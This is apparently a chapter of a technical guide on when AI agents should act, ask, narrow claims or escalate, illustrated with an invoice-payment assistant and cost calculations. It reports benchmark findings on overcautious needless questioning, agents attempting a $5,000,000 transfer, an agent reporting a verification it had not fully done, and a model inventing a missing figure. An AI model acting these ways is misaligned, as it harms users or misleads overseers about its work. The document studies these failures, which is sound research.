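Machines that read printed characters posed a simple version of this problem in the 1950s and 1960s. A machine could identify a character and risk misreading it, or reject it and leave it for a rescan or a manual inspection. C. K. Chow of IBM worked out the best policy in papers from 1957 and 1970, both of which appear in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). His rule uses three costs:

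t = (cost of rejecting − cost of being right) / (cost of an error − cost of being right)

The machine should reject a character when the most likely reading has a probability below 1 − t. If a correct reading costs nothing, an error costs £100 and a rejection costs £5, then t is 0.05, and the machine should accept only readings that are at least 95% likely to be right. At exactly 95%, the expected loss from an error is 5% of £100, which equals the £5 cost of a rejection. More generally, a system should handle a case itself only when the expected loss from error is below the cost of the alternative.

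Chow also showed that t is the rate at which extra rejections prevent errors. At t = 0.05, rejecting another 100 characters near the threshold prevents about five errors but also rejects about 95 characters that the machine would have read correctly. The extra rejections are worthwhile only because an error is 20 times as bad as a rejection.

The rule assumes exact probabilities. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that the rule is unsuitable when a system estimates its confidence from data, as language models and most other systems do. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the same rule to AI agents and show that a constant bias in the estimates shifts the threshold by the same amount. If an agent overstates its chances of success by 10 percentage points and waits for 95% confidence, it will act when its actual chance is 85%.

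### Several responses to one invoice

Chow's machine had only one alternative to answering. The invoice assistant has several, and each has its own cost and leaves its own chance of error. The best one has the lowest value of

cost of the response + remaining chance of error × loss from an error

Suppose, with invented figures, that paying an ordinary invoice for amount *A* has a 4% chance of being wrong, and that a wrong payment loses the whole amount. Calling the supplier costs £6 in staff time and reduces the chance of error to 0.4%. A full review by a person costs £30 and reduces it to 0.2%.

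| Response | Expected cost | £40 invoice | £4,000 invoice | £40,000 invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay now and state the gap | 0.04A | **£1.60** | £160 | £1,600 |
| Call the supplier first | £6 + 0.004A | £6.16 | **£22** | £166 |
| Send it to a person | £30 + 0.002A | £30.08 | £38 | **£110** |

Calling becomes cheaper than paying at once when 0.036A exceeds £6, or when A is above about £167. A review becomes cheaper than a call when 0.002A exceeds the extra £24, or when A is above £12,000. The assistant is 96% confident in all three cases, but each has a different best response.

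The lower boundary depends heavily on the 4%. If the true chance of error were 8% and a call still reduced it to 0.4%, calling would be worthwhile for invoices above £79. For the Tarnbrook invoice, the earlier estimate gave a 46% chance that the account number was right. With a 54% chance of error, a call pays for itself on any invoice above about £11. Paying the £2,640 at once would have an expected cost of about £1,426, compared with £17 if somebody calls first, so the estimate could be far off without changing the decision.

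Holding the payment costs nothing before its due date, so the assistant can wait for the supplier to call back. Waiting doesn't reduce the chance of error by itself, though. It helps only if somebody uses the time to find something out. After the due date, delay has a price. If no check can finish in time and paying late costs £50, the boundary between paying and calling rises from £167 to about £1,556. (How to hold an action safely is the subject of "Deferring an action".)

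### What makes a case risky

The risk depends on whether a payment can be reversed as well as on the amount of money. If the bank can usually recover half of a misdirected payment, both boundaries double, to about £333 and £24,000. A reader who can check the answer lowers the remaining chance of error, but a payment program that receives the answer directly does no checking. Delay adds to the cost of every response except acting at once. If the harm falls on somebody outside the company, the company may leave it out of its calculations.

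These features can matter more than how hard the question is. Abbas and colleagues give the example of a customer-support assistant that may draft an explanation of a refund but may not issue the refund without a separate check. Explaining the refund may be harder than issuing it, but a person can correct the explanation before any money is paid out.

Averages are also less useful when the possible loss is severe. A 1% chance of losing £1 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of £10,000. A large company may treat the two as equal, but losing £1 million could bankrupt a small one, which then couldn't average the loss over later invoices.

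### When doing nothing is the dangerous choice

Rejecting a case can sometimes do more harm than deciding it wrongly, although Chow's rule treats rejection as the safe, less harmful option. Suppose the invoice is for a factory's fire insurance and the cover lapses at midnight. Holding the payment could leave the factory uninsured, which might be far worse than sending one premium to the wrong account.

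Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, include the cost of refusing in their threshold. If a right answer is worth 1, an error costs *L* and a needless refusal costs *C*, a model should answer when its chance of being right is at least

(L − C) / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 9 for an error, the threshold is 90% if there is no penalty for refusing and 70% if the penalty for refusing is 2. If the penalty for refusing is also 9, the threshold is zero, so the model should always give its best answer.

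A low probability can be a good reason to act. Suppose an assistant monitors hospital patients' readings and can call a nurse. If missing a case of sepsis does 99 times as much harm as a needless call, the assistant should call whenever the chance of sepsis is above 1%. At 5%, the patient very probably does not have sepsis, but the assistant should still call.

Asking is often a useful middle course between acting and doing nothing. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a 1999 program that read emails in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing below one threshold, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment above a higher one, and asked the user in between.

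The thresholds depend on the situation. If a user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program should act at a lower probability that the user wants help. It should wait for a higher probability when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted interruption is then more disruptive. LookOut let users set the value of each outcome, or set the thresholds directly.

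### Harms with a price and harms with a limit

Abbas and colleagues turn this kind of calculation into a framework for whole systems, called risk-adjusted deployment efficiency (RADE). The expected cost of one request is

cost of first answer + P(retry) × cost of retry + P(review) × cost of review + Σ p(k) × L(k)

where *p(k)* is the probability of a failure of type *k* and *L(k)* is the damage it does. RADE subtracts this cost from the value of the requests that the system completes correctly.

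Suppose the first answer costs £0.05, the assistant calls the supplier about 20% of invoices at £6 each, and it sends 2% to a reviewer at £30 each. If 0.3% of payments are still wrong and lose £1,000 on average, the total is £0.05 + £1.20 + £0.60 + £3.00 = £4.85. A model that costs ten times as much per answer but cuts wrong payments to 0.2% would bring the total down to £4.30. (These figures are invented, and they count the calls as retries.)

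Abbas and colleagues subtract cost from value because dividing value by cost would favour systems that do very little. In their example, each completed request is worth $1. One system completes 20% of requests at $0.01 per request, and another completes 90% at $0.10. The first has a higher ratio of value to cost (20 versus 9), but the second produces more net value per request ($0.80 versus $0.19).

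The sum includes only harms that have a defensible price, such as a refund issued by mistake. For harms such as a severe clinical error or the disclosure of sensitive personal data, the framework sets a maximum probability. A system has to meet these limits before anyone compares net values, so no saving can make up for breaking one. For example, the company could put a price on wrong payments but allow the assistant to reveal an employee's bank details in at most one request in 100,000. A version that did so once in 10,000 requests would be unacceptable however much it saved.

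Setting a limit on the failure rate avoids assigning a value to the harm, but someone still has to choose the limit, and it is hard to verify that a system meets a very low one. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that a system meets a limit of one in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

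RADE is conceptual, and Abbas and colleagues report no experiment. Its most useful contribution may be the question "Which escalation should follow which uncertainty?" Their term "escalation" includes asking for information, retrieving another source, using a stronger model and blocking an action, as well as human review.

### Which response suits which gap

The table below applies that question to the four gaps. At low risk, a mistake would cause less trouble than a check, or the reader could easily correct it. At medium risk, a mistake would cause more trouble than a simple check. At high risk, the harm would be severe or hard to reverse, or would fall on someone who can't object in time.

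| Gap | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing source | Answer and state what the search did not find, because looking further costs more than a mistake | Ask for the document, because whoever holds it can settle the matter | Defer until the document arrives, and escalate if it does not, because its absence may be a sign of fraud |
| Low-confidence match | Report a possible match and the runner-up, because the reader can compare them | Ask for an identifier such as a registration number, because rereading the same fields adds nothing | Escalate and take no action on the match alone, because a false match can harm an outsider |
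| Stale record | Answer with an "as of" date, because the record is probably still right | Ask the source to confirm it, because only new information can show a change | Defer until the source confirms it, because the action may be impossible to undo |
| Unsupported inference | Narrow the claim to what the evidence shows, because this costs almost nothing | Narrow the claim and ask for the missing evidence, because the reader may need the full conclusion | Narrow the claim and escalate, because someone with authority should decide whether to accept the assumption |

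No experiment has tested these assignments, so they are a starting point. The rows differ because each gap needs a different remedy. For example, a reviewer who sees the same outdated record as the assistant can't tell whether the supplier has changed banks either.

The right-hand column assumes that waiting is safe. When it isn't, the assistant should escalate at once and take whatever protective step is easiest to reverse. ("Asking for more data and narrowing the claim" and "Sending a case to a person" explain how to carry out the other responses.)

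### Whether models follow the costs

A developer could state the costs in the prompt and let the model decide. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this on eight models, none of which was a late-2026 flagship. The models made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate. The prompt gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for that kind of case.

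With no costs stated, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B escalated half the time at about 55% accuracy. Four other models still did so above 90%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold, so a company that switches models may change its escalation policy without noticing.

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the right threshold for acting. This barely helped Qwen3.5-9B, whose share of correct choices rose from 62.0% to 63.9%. When it could also reason at length, its share rose to 78.8%. With both changes, GPT-5-mini's share rose from 64.7% to 87.1%.

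Training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the cost calculation raised its score to almost 100%, even on a task it wasn't trained on. But when the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the trained model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Models can evidently learn the arithmetic, but they still need a reliable probability for it.

In other tests, models responded even less to the penalty for errors. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that they kept answering as the penalty rose, even when abstaining would have scored better. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

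*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows that a model can abstain often without adjusting to the stakes. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with a stated confidence threshold of 75%. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points. Larger models may respond better, since the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, though not enough.

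Greater ability doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Lei and colleagues had language models judge which of 15,000 questions would do the most harm if answered wrongly, and compared a selection of these judgements with human ones. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%. Gemini still scored higher, 0.82 to 0.73, on a measure that weights errors by the harm they would do, largely because it declined 92% of the questions it should have declined, while Sol declined 62%. Half of the test questions were ones a model should decline, which is probably a far higher share than in ordinary use and favours cautious models.

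It is therefore safer for ordinary software to apply the threshold, using probabilities measured on past cases.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal risk control is a way of choosing a threshold from past cases so that the average loss on new ones stays within a target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with *n* cases whose outcomes are known. For the invoices, the loss could be 1 if the assistant pays by itself and the payment is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The company then chooses the most lenient threshold at which

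(total loss on past cases + largest possible loss on one case) / (n + 1) ≤ target

The second term in the brackets allows for the worst possible result on the next case. With 999 past invoices and a target of 1%, the company can use the lowest confidence threshold that would have let through at most nine wrong payments. With 99 past invoices, the threshold can't have let through any wrong payments. With fewer than 99, no threshold qualifies, and the assistant isn't allowed to pay any invoice by itself.

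The method works with badly calibrated scores, but it assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. It also assumes that the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

The guarantee here applies only to error rates that cannot rise as the threshold gets stricter. It therefore covers wrong payments as a share of all invoices, but not selective risk (the share of the assistant's own payments that are wrong), which can rise. If the assistant pays half of the invoices itself, a 1% guarantee allows 2% of its own payments to be wrong.

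Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses versions that do limit selective risk, but they need much more data. In the simplest one, at 90% confidence, the observed error rate must be below the target by at least

√(ln 20 / 2n)

where *n* is the number of past cases that the system would have handled itself. For 1,000 cases the margin is 3.9 percentage points. A 1% target would take about 15,000 cases, even if none of them contained an error. Tighter formulas help, but at strict targets the best one could certify only 80 of the 716 configurations that Kotte tested.

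Kotte also gives a quick test of whether a target error rate is realistic. If a model is wrong on a share μ of all cases and the target for the cases it keeps is α, it must leave at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all cases to someone else. A model with 24% errors and a 10% target must leave at least 15.6%, and it can get close to that minimum only if its confidence scores rank the errors last.

Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee is an average over both the past cases and the new one, according to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). A company has only one set of past cases, which may be unusually easy. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) notes that the company's observed error rate can therefore exceed the target without contradicting the theorem.

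#### When the population changes

The assumption of exchangeability fails when the kind of cases that arrive changes. Suppose fake invoices made up 0.5% of past cases and a new fraud raises that to 3%. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows that the average rate of wrong answers can rise by as much as the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new populations. Here that difference is at most 2.5 percentage points, so a 1% target could become a 3.5% error rate.

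When Kotte applied thresholds from one dataset to another, they missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each result helped when the change was gradual, but it didn't solve the problem. Moon had a similar problem with an external threshold calibrated on one set of trivia questions. On a different set, with a stated threshold of 75%, it scored worse than just offering the model "I abstain" as a reply.

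If a company knows how its mix of cases has changed, it can give more weight to past cases of the kinds that have become more common. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee as long as similar cases still have similar outcomes. Fraudsters who learn to imitate genuine invoices break that condition too, so the company needs to recheck the threshold on recent cases with known outcomes.

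### Who sets the costs

Whoever chooses the costs and limits in all of these calculations largely decides the result. The £167 boundary is based only on the company's own costs. If each wrong payment also cost the supplier £200, because it had to wait for its money and chase it, including that loss would make a call cheaper than paying at once, however small the invoice.

Abbas and colleagues argue that the damage should include harm to everyone affected, even if the operator would not have to pay for it. Otherwise a system can look efficient because the people it harms are cheap to compensate. Abbas and colleagues also think operators should not set the figures alone, since low loss estimates and loose limits make their systems look better. Regulators, independent auditors or the people who bear the risk could help set them, and the operator should at least publish the figures with its reasons.

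Publishing the £167 boundary could help fraudsters, who would send invoices for £160 to stay below it. The company could show the exact figure only to an auditor and check some small invoices at random.

An average error rate can also hide whom the errors affect. A system with a 1% error rate overall might have a rate of 0.5% for most suppliers but 10.5% for a group that makes up a twentieth of the total, perhaps because its software handles their names badly. The invoice rule itself treats suppliers unequally, since it leaves bills under £167 with a 4% chance of error but has larger ones checked. Abbas and colleagues accept that customers who pay more may get faster service, but they want the limits on severe harm to apply to every affected group and to low-value requests.

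A company could meet that demand by applying conformal risk control to each group separately. But a group with fewer than 99 past cases can't support a 1% guarantee, so the assistant would have to send all of that group's invoices to a person. That would protect those suppliers from the assistant's errors, but they might wait longer for their money.

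## Asking for more data and narrowing the claim

When an invoice is too risky to pay as it stands but not worth a full review, the assistant can ask for a missing fact or make a more limited claim. A question takes somebody's time, though, and a limited claim may be useless to someone who needs the full answer.

### When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking only if at least one of its possible answers would change what the system does. The expected gain is called the value of information, an idea that *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) credits to work from the 1960s:

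value of a question = expected cost of the best choice now − expected cost of the best choice after the answer

The system should ask if this value exceeds the cost of asking, including the interruption.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an established supplier sends an invoice for £400 and there is a 5% chance that its bank details are out of date. A wrong payment loses the whole amount, and a review by a person costs £30. The example assumes that reviews and answers to questions are always right. If the assistant can't ask anything, it should pay, because the expected loss of £20 is less than the cost of a review. However, there are two questions it could ask first.

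| | "Has your bank account changed?" | "Which of our two sites ordered this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | No (95%) or yes (5%) | North (50%) or south (50%) |
| What the assistant does next | Pays after "no", sends to review after "yes" | Pays either way |
| Expected cost after the answer | 5% of £30 = £1.50 | £20 |
| Value of the question | £18.50 | £0 |
| Cost of asking | £6 | £1 |
| Net gain | £12.50 | −£1 |

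The assistant is much less sure about the site than about the account, so a system that always asked about its greatest uncertainty would ask about the site, which would be useless. Even a relevant answer is useless if it doesn't change the decision. If the assistant learned that the supplier had recently moved offices, and that raised the risk from 5% to 7%, the expected loss would be £28 and the assistant should still pay.

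*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents* reports that an assistant using this rule completed more tasks with fewer questions than one that tried to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Without any tuning, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. Both methods depend on the model's estimates of how likely each answer is. For testing, *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids relying on these estimates by using planning tasks in which a solver can calculate exactly how much each hidden fact could change the best plan.

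### Where to get the missing fact

The assistant can often find a missing fact without interrupting anyone. *LHAW* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, notes that an agent can fill some gaps by exploring its surroundings, for example by listing a folder's contents.

Searching again makes sense if the document probably exists and the first search may have missed it. But in Minecraft tests by Thakur and colleagues, extra searches made models less likely to admit that an answer was missing. An outdated record can be replaced with a fresh one, but the new copy has to come from the source that maintains the information, such as a company register. A tool can calculate or test something, such as the VAT on an order or whether an account number has valid check digits.

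Some facts, such as a price that a buyer agreed to by phone, are not recorded in any system, so the assistant has to ask a person. This is usually the slowest option, unless the person is already in the conversation and can answer in a few seconds.

### Missed questions

For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and made each one's goal, context or constraints ambiguous or removed them. They ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage what it reads. On the altered tasks, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth. Agents could sometimes work out what was meant, so not asking wasn't always a mistake. But success fell from 76.5% with full instructions to between 0% and 33.7%, depending on what was unclear.

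The agents did worst when a rule was missing. They completed 77.5% of those tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but followed the original restrictions in only 4.7% of runs. The test is harsh, because nobody had told them the rule, but it shows that a missing rule is harder to notice than a missing goal, which usually stops the work. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering every question the agents asked would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a rule was missing.

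An AI system can notice that information is missing and still not ask for it. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced the whole task description with "xxxx". Some responses acknowledged that the task was missing but took an action anyway.

Medical tests show similar failures. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed either the correct option or the clinical details from 100 exam questions and added an option for reporting what was missing. Claude Opus 4.8 still chose a wrong answer to 18 questions in one version and 20 in the other. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) found that GPT-6 models scored 9.46 to 11.58 points lower with a private, hurried patient than with an open, well-informed one. Part of the difference may be due to the informed patient volunteering more. In one conversation, a caregiver asked GPT-6 Sol to stay focused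 on the next steps, and it did so without obtaining some of the missing medical history.

*PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested models on deciding whether hospital incidents were reportable under Minnesota's rules. Models could query a simulated health record, and a decisive fact was missing from 1,362 of the 5,074 cases. The F1 score for asking in the right cases, which penalises both missed and needless questions, was 88.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 82.2% for GPT-5.5, but only 36.5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

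In another 257 cases the facts were complete but the rules were unclear, so no query could help and the correct response was to escalate. GPT-5.5 scored 79.7% at recognising these cases, while the older GPT-5 scored 12.8%.

### Needless questions

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, measured needless questions separately. They gave three models between a quarter and all of the evidence on each of 50 simulated patients. A model could diagnose, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. When given all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more in 50% of cases, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 6% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 2%. Some of these questions may have been reasonable, because the models weren't told they had all the evidence and a real patient might have had more to say.

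Qwen's questions also helped little when there was something to learn. It made a diagnosis in 67.6% of cases after a fact it had chosen and in 57.1% after a random one. Yang and Wu consider this difference inconclusive, and the chosen facts did not reliably increase the number of correct diagnoses.

Asking more questions can do harm. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) found that longer medical consultations mostly added more of the same unproductive questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studied 700 incomplete software tasks, warns that irrelevant answers can cancel out the benefit of useful ones. It makes sense to stop when no missing information could change the conclusion, but *When to Stop Asking* (2026) notes that few tests check for this.

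Data from everyday use is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, its coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the complex ones, it asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a blog post by the software company Cosmic. The most common reason for Claude to stop was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while clarifying a vague request accounted for 13%. Anthropic cautions that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments, so these rates don't show whether the questions were worth asking. ("Deferring an action" covers requests for clarification in a test of when agents should hold back.)

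### Choosing how specific to be

If nobody can supply the missing fact, or asking would take too much time or effort, the system can give a less specific answer. Asked what the drug lovastatin treats, it could reply "familial hyperlipidemia", "a lipid disorder" or "unknown". Familial hyperlipidemia is a lipid disorder, so the second answer is true whenever the first is, and sometimes when the first is false, but it gives the reader less information.

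Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure how much less. For a claim about a person, their formula is

information = 1 − log(people the claim fits) / log(all people)

The public database Wikidata lists about 12.35 million people, including 20,313 born in London and 135,340 born in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. The score reflects how many possibilities a claim rules out, not how useful the claim is. If a doctor would do the same for every lipid disorder, "lipid disorder" is as useful to her as a more specific diagnosis.

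### When a page names only the category

A page can support a broad answer but not a specific one. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) studied how models respond in this situation in *CLADE* (Category-Level Answering from Deficient Evidence). They asked small open models which disease a drug treats or should not be used for, and offered five diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". Some pages named the exact disease, some named only its family, such as hyperlipidemia, and some named neither.

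Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of the questions when the page named neither and on 55.3% when it named the family. This comparison overstates the page's effect because the two groups contained different questions, and Qwen abstained less on the second group even without a page. Correcting for this reduced the difference to 1.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Across three models of similar size, however, the corrected drop in abstention was 13.8 points. Wrong answers rose by 7.7 points and right ones by 6.1, so about half of the extra answers were wrong.

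The researchers then took 130 questions whose pages named the exact disease and, without changing the questions, made two versions of each page. One replaced the disease's name with the name of its family, and the other removed every sentence that mentioned the disease. Qwen abstained on 70.0% of questions when the sentences were removed and 43.8% when the family name was there. Across the three models, abstention was an average of 17.4 points lower with the family name, which is good evidence that the name itself made them answer. Wrong answers made up only 5.1 of those points, perhaps because the models already knew many of these facts.

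Rayeed and colleagues tried three fixes:

- **Filtering by confidence** worked poorly because wrong guesses were often confident. When a page said only that moxifloxacin treats pneumonia, all five models tested chose a specific pneumonia, one of them with a confidence of 1.00.
- **Using a larger model** didn't help. When the page named only the family, 58.4% of the answers from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were right, compared with 59.4% for the 7-billion one.
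- **Telling models to abstain** when a page named only a broad category raised abstention on those pages by 15.2 points. It also raised it by 9.1 points on pages that named the exact disease, so the models had mostly become more cautious in general.

The study didn't test frontier models, and its answer key was incomplete. Legionnaires' disease, for example, counted as a wrong answer for moxifloxacin, although the drug treats it.

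The name of a disease family can still lead to the exact answer through an ontology, a structured list of disease types. When the correct family was given, the ontology produced a list, typically of 14 diseases, that included the answer 98.5% of the time. Choosing the family was much harder, because an article about a drug also mentions side effects and other conditions. Matching words in the article to names in the ontology produced a usable list containing the answer for 19.8% of 410 facts. Having Qwen choose the family raised that to 30.0%.

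The whole process found a correct disease for 26.8% of facts, up from 10.0%. Part of this result came from a crude shortcut, picking the disease on the list with the most research papers, whatever the drug. For the other 73%, the system would do better to report the family and say that it couldn't determine the exact disease.

### Removing claims to meet an error target

A long answer usually mixes solid claims with doubtful ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove the doubtful ones until the chance that any false claim remains is below a target. Their method, conformal factuality, works as follows:

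1. Split each answer into separate claims and score them, for example by generating five more answers and counting how many contain the same claim.
2. For each of *n* past answers that people have checked, find the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim.
3. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate.

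With 50 checked answers and an acceptable error rate of 20%, this is the 41st threshold. The guarantee covers the whole shortened answer. Like the guarantee from conformal risk control, it holds on average and assumes that new cases resemble past ones.

The method raised the share of GPT-4's short biographies with no false claims from roughly a quarter to about 80%, but it removed about half of the claims. On questions people typed into Google, it raised the share of answers with no false claims by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims.

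The shortened answers can leave out requests for clarification as well as detail. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and said it needed more information to tell which one the user meant. The shortened version described only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. Its description was accurate, but a reader would no longer know that the name was ambiguous.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that an answer with no claims left in it also counts as correct. They propose also measuring how many answers still contain a claim and how many contain enough to answer the question. In their tests, the guarantee failed when the checked answers came from a different model or when the new answers contained plausible false claims.

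In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) show that shortening answers to meet a factuality target can remove most of their claims. They tested two small models on questions that may need several rounds of retrieval, with a 95% target. Between 95.8% and 97.2% of the shortened answers passed, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% of the originals. But only 4.4% to 31.1% of the claims survived, and in the worst case only 9.7% of the answers had any content left.

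In that worst case, between 2.8% and 4.2% of all answers failed. An empty answer can't fail, so the failure rate among non-empty answers was much higher, with 29% to 43% containing an unsupported claim. That is about as bad as the original answers, so nearly all of the improvement came from returning empty answers. The small sample may be part of the problem. With 30 checked answers and a 95% target, the formula selects the highest of the 30 thresholds, so one confident mistake can set the threshold for all answers.

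Later methods try to keep more of the original answer. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) deals with chains of reasoning, where removing one step can leave the next without support. It keeps only claims that are correct and coherent together. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites doubtful claims in more general terms.

Goren and colleagues do the same for long answers. The model rates its confidence in each claim and writes a series of vaguer versions of the doubtful ones, such as the month, year or century of a birthday. The system uses the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold, and drops the claim if none is. When the two methods retained equal amounts of information, this one had an average share of false claims 20.7% lower in biographies and 13.2% lower in answers on other subjects than removing doubtful claims did.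 It can't catch false claims that the model rates with high confidence.

### When a narrower answer misleads

A true but vague answer can hide the fact that the system hasn't answered the question. Rayeed and colleagues also asked some of their questions without a list of options. When the page named only the disease's family, the prompt told the models to reply "Not enough information to tell". No model gave the exact disease in these cases, but 17.5% to 45.0% of the answers gave the family as if it were the disease. One reply was "acute myeloid leukemia" when the question was about a genetic subtype of it, and a reader who needed the subtype could easily take that for a complete answer.

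A broad category may also include cases that need different treatment. "Pneumonia" covers both bacterial and viral infections, but antibiotics work only against the bacterial ones. The system can check whether it would recommend the same action for everything in the category. If it would, the broader answer is enough for that decision. Otherwise, the system should ask for the missing detail or say plainly that it is missing.

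Suppose a manager asks the invoice assistant whether the brackets have arrived. A weak reply would be:

> According to the invoice, Tarnbrook dispatched the 400 brackets on 24 November.

This is true, but it answers a different question, and a busy manager may take it as a yes. A better reply would be:

> I can't tell whether the brackets have arrived. The invoice records only that Tarnbrook dispatched them on 24 November. Warehouse staff can check.

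## Deferring an action

If the assistant wrongly says that the brackets have arrived, it can correct itself when the warehouse replies, but a correction won't recover £2,640 paid into the wrong account. Actions also usually take several steps, and the reason to stop may appear only midway. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. If the agent cancels first and then finds no window seat, the traveller is left without a flight.

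### Looking up, verifying and committing

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort an agent's tools into three kinds. A lookup tool reads information, a verify tool checks whether a condition holds, and a commit tool changes something. For the flight, the agent should look up the free seats, verify the traveller's booking, and only then commit.

An agent should finish every check that could change its decision before it takes the first step that nobody can undo. That step may come after the first commit, because a harmless change, such as saving a draft, is also a commit. When a task has several commits, their order matters too. For example, if a new ticket is refundable, the agent should book it before cancelling the old one.

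An agent can also run a check that doesn't test everything it needs to confirm. In one task, Gemini 3 Flash had to confirm a user's health and location records, in which two entries were ten minutes and about 7 km apart. It ran a verification tool that compared only the times, then reported that everything agreed. Liu and colleagues count this as an error because nobody walks that fast. The user could have been in a car, but the report was still unsupported because the tool hadn't checked the locations.

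### A test of when not to act

AgentAbstain contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, which gives the agent a reason to abstain from one of them. An agent gets the pair right only if it abstains from that task and acts on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

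An agent counts as abstaining if it refuses or asks a question and has not carried out the action. Software checks the log of tool calls for the action, and a language model judges whether the reply is a refusal or a question. In about half of the pairs, the user wants only a report, so only the reply counts.

There are eight reasons to hold back. The table gives the share of pairs that agents got right, with averages calculated from the scores of all 17 models.

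| Reason to hold back | Example | Average | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | Send "the patient's record", with no patient named | 51.0% | 69.4% | 55.3% |
| Ambiguous instruction | "Clean up my Gmail" | 38.9% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Contradictory demands | Book the same cabin class and a different one | 33.3% | 63.5% | 68.6% |
| High stakes | Post salary details to the whole company | 36.4% | 53.3% | 48.1% |
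| No suitable tool | Send a Slack message using only email tools | 67.1% | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| Essential tool fails | The third of four steps always returns an error | 55.6% | 49.2% | 66.3% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says 2 pm, the calendar says 3 pm | 27.6% | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Danger found midway | Files due for deletion carry a "do not delete" label | 55.5% | 74.2% | 66.7% |
| All eight | | 45.7% | 59.5% | 59.4% |

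Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, but its lead over Opus 4.7 is far too small to be meaningful. Agents did best when they had no suitable tool, perhaps because they couldn't continue without one. They can keep working when evidence conflicts, and no model got more than 40% of those pairs right. An invoice assistant would face such a conflict if the invoice and the supplier's record gave different account numbers.

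High stakes did not make agents reliably cautious either. When a user asked for a $5,000,000 transfer from a personal account, three models attempted it, and the transfer failed only because the account held $4,825.33. Over the whole test, agents abstained correctly no more often on tasks that would have changed something (58.5%) than on those that needed only a report (61.8%).

The scores are approximate. Each model attempted each task once, so the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, and Opus 4.7 scored 64.1% when Liu and colleagues ran it in a different harness. Three annotators approved 94% to 98% of a sample of 100 pairs, but what counts as "high stakes" is partly a matter of taste, since some users would find a request for confirmation annoying.

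All 17 models also have successors or newer rivals. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did well at abstaining in the EarthRecord test, but its questions were about satellite images, so the result doesn't show whether they would stop before cancelling a flight.

### Abstention after the fact

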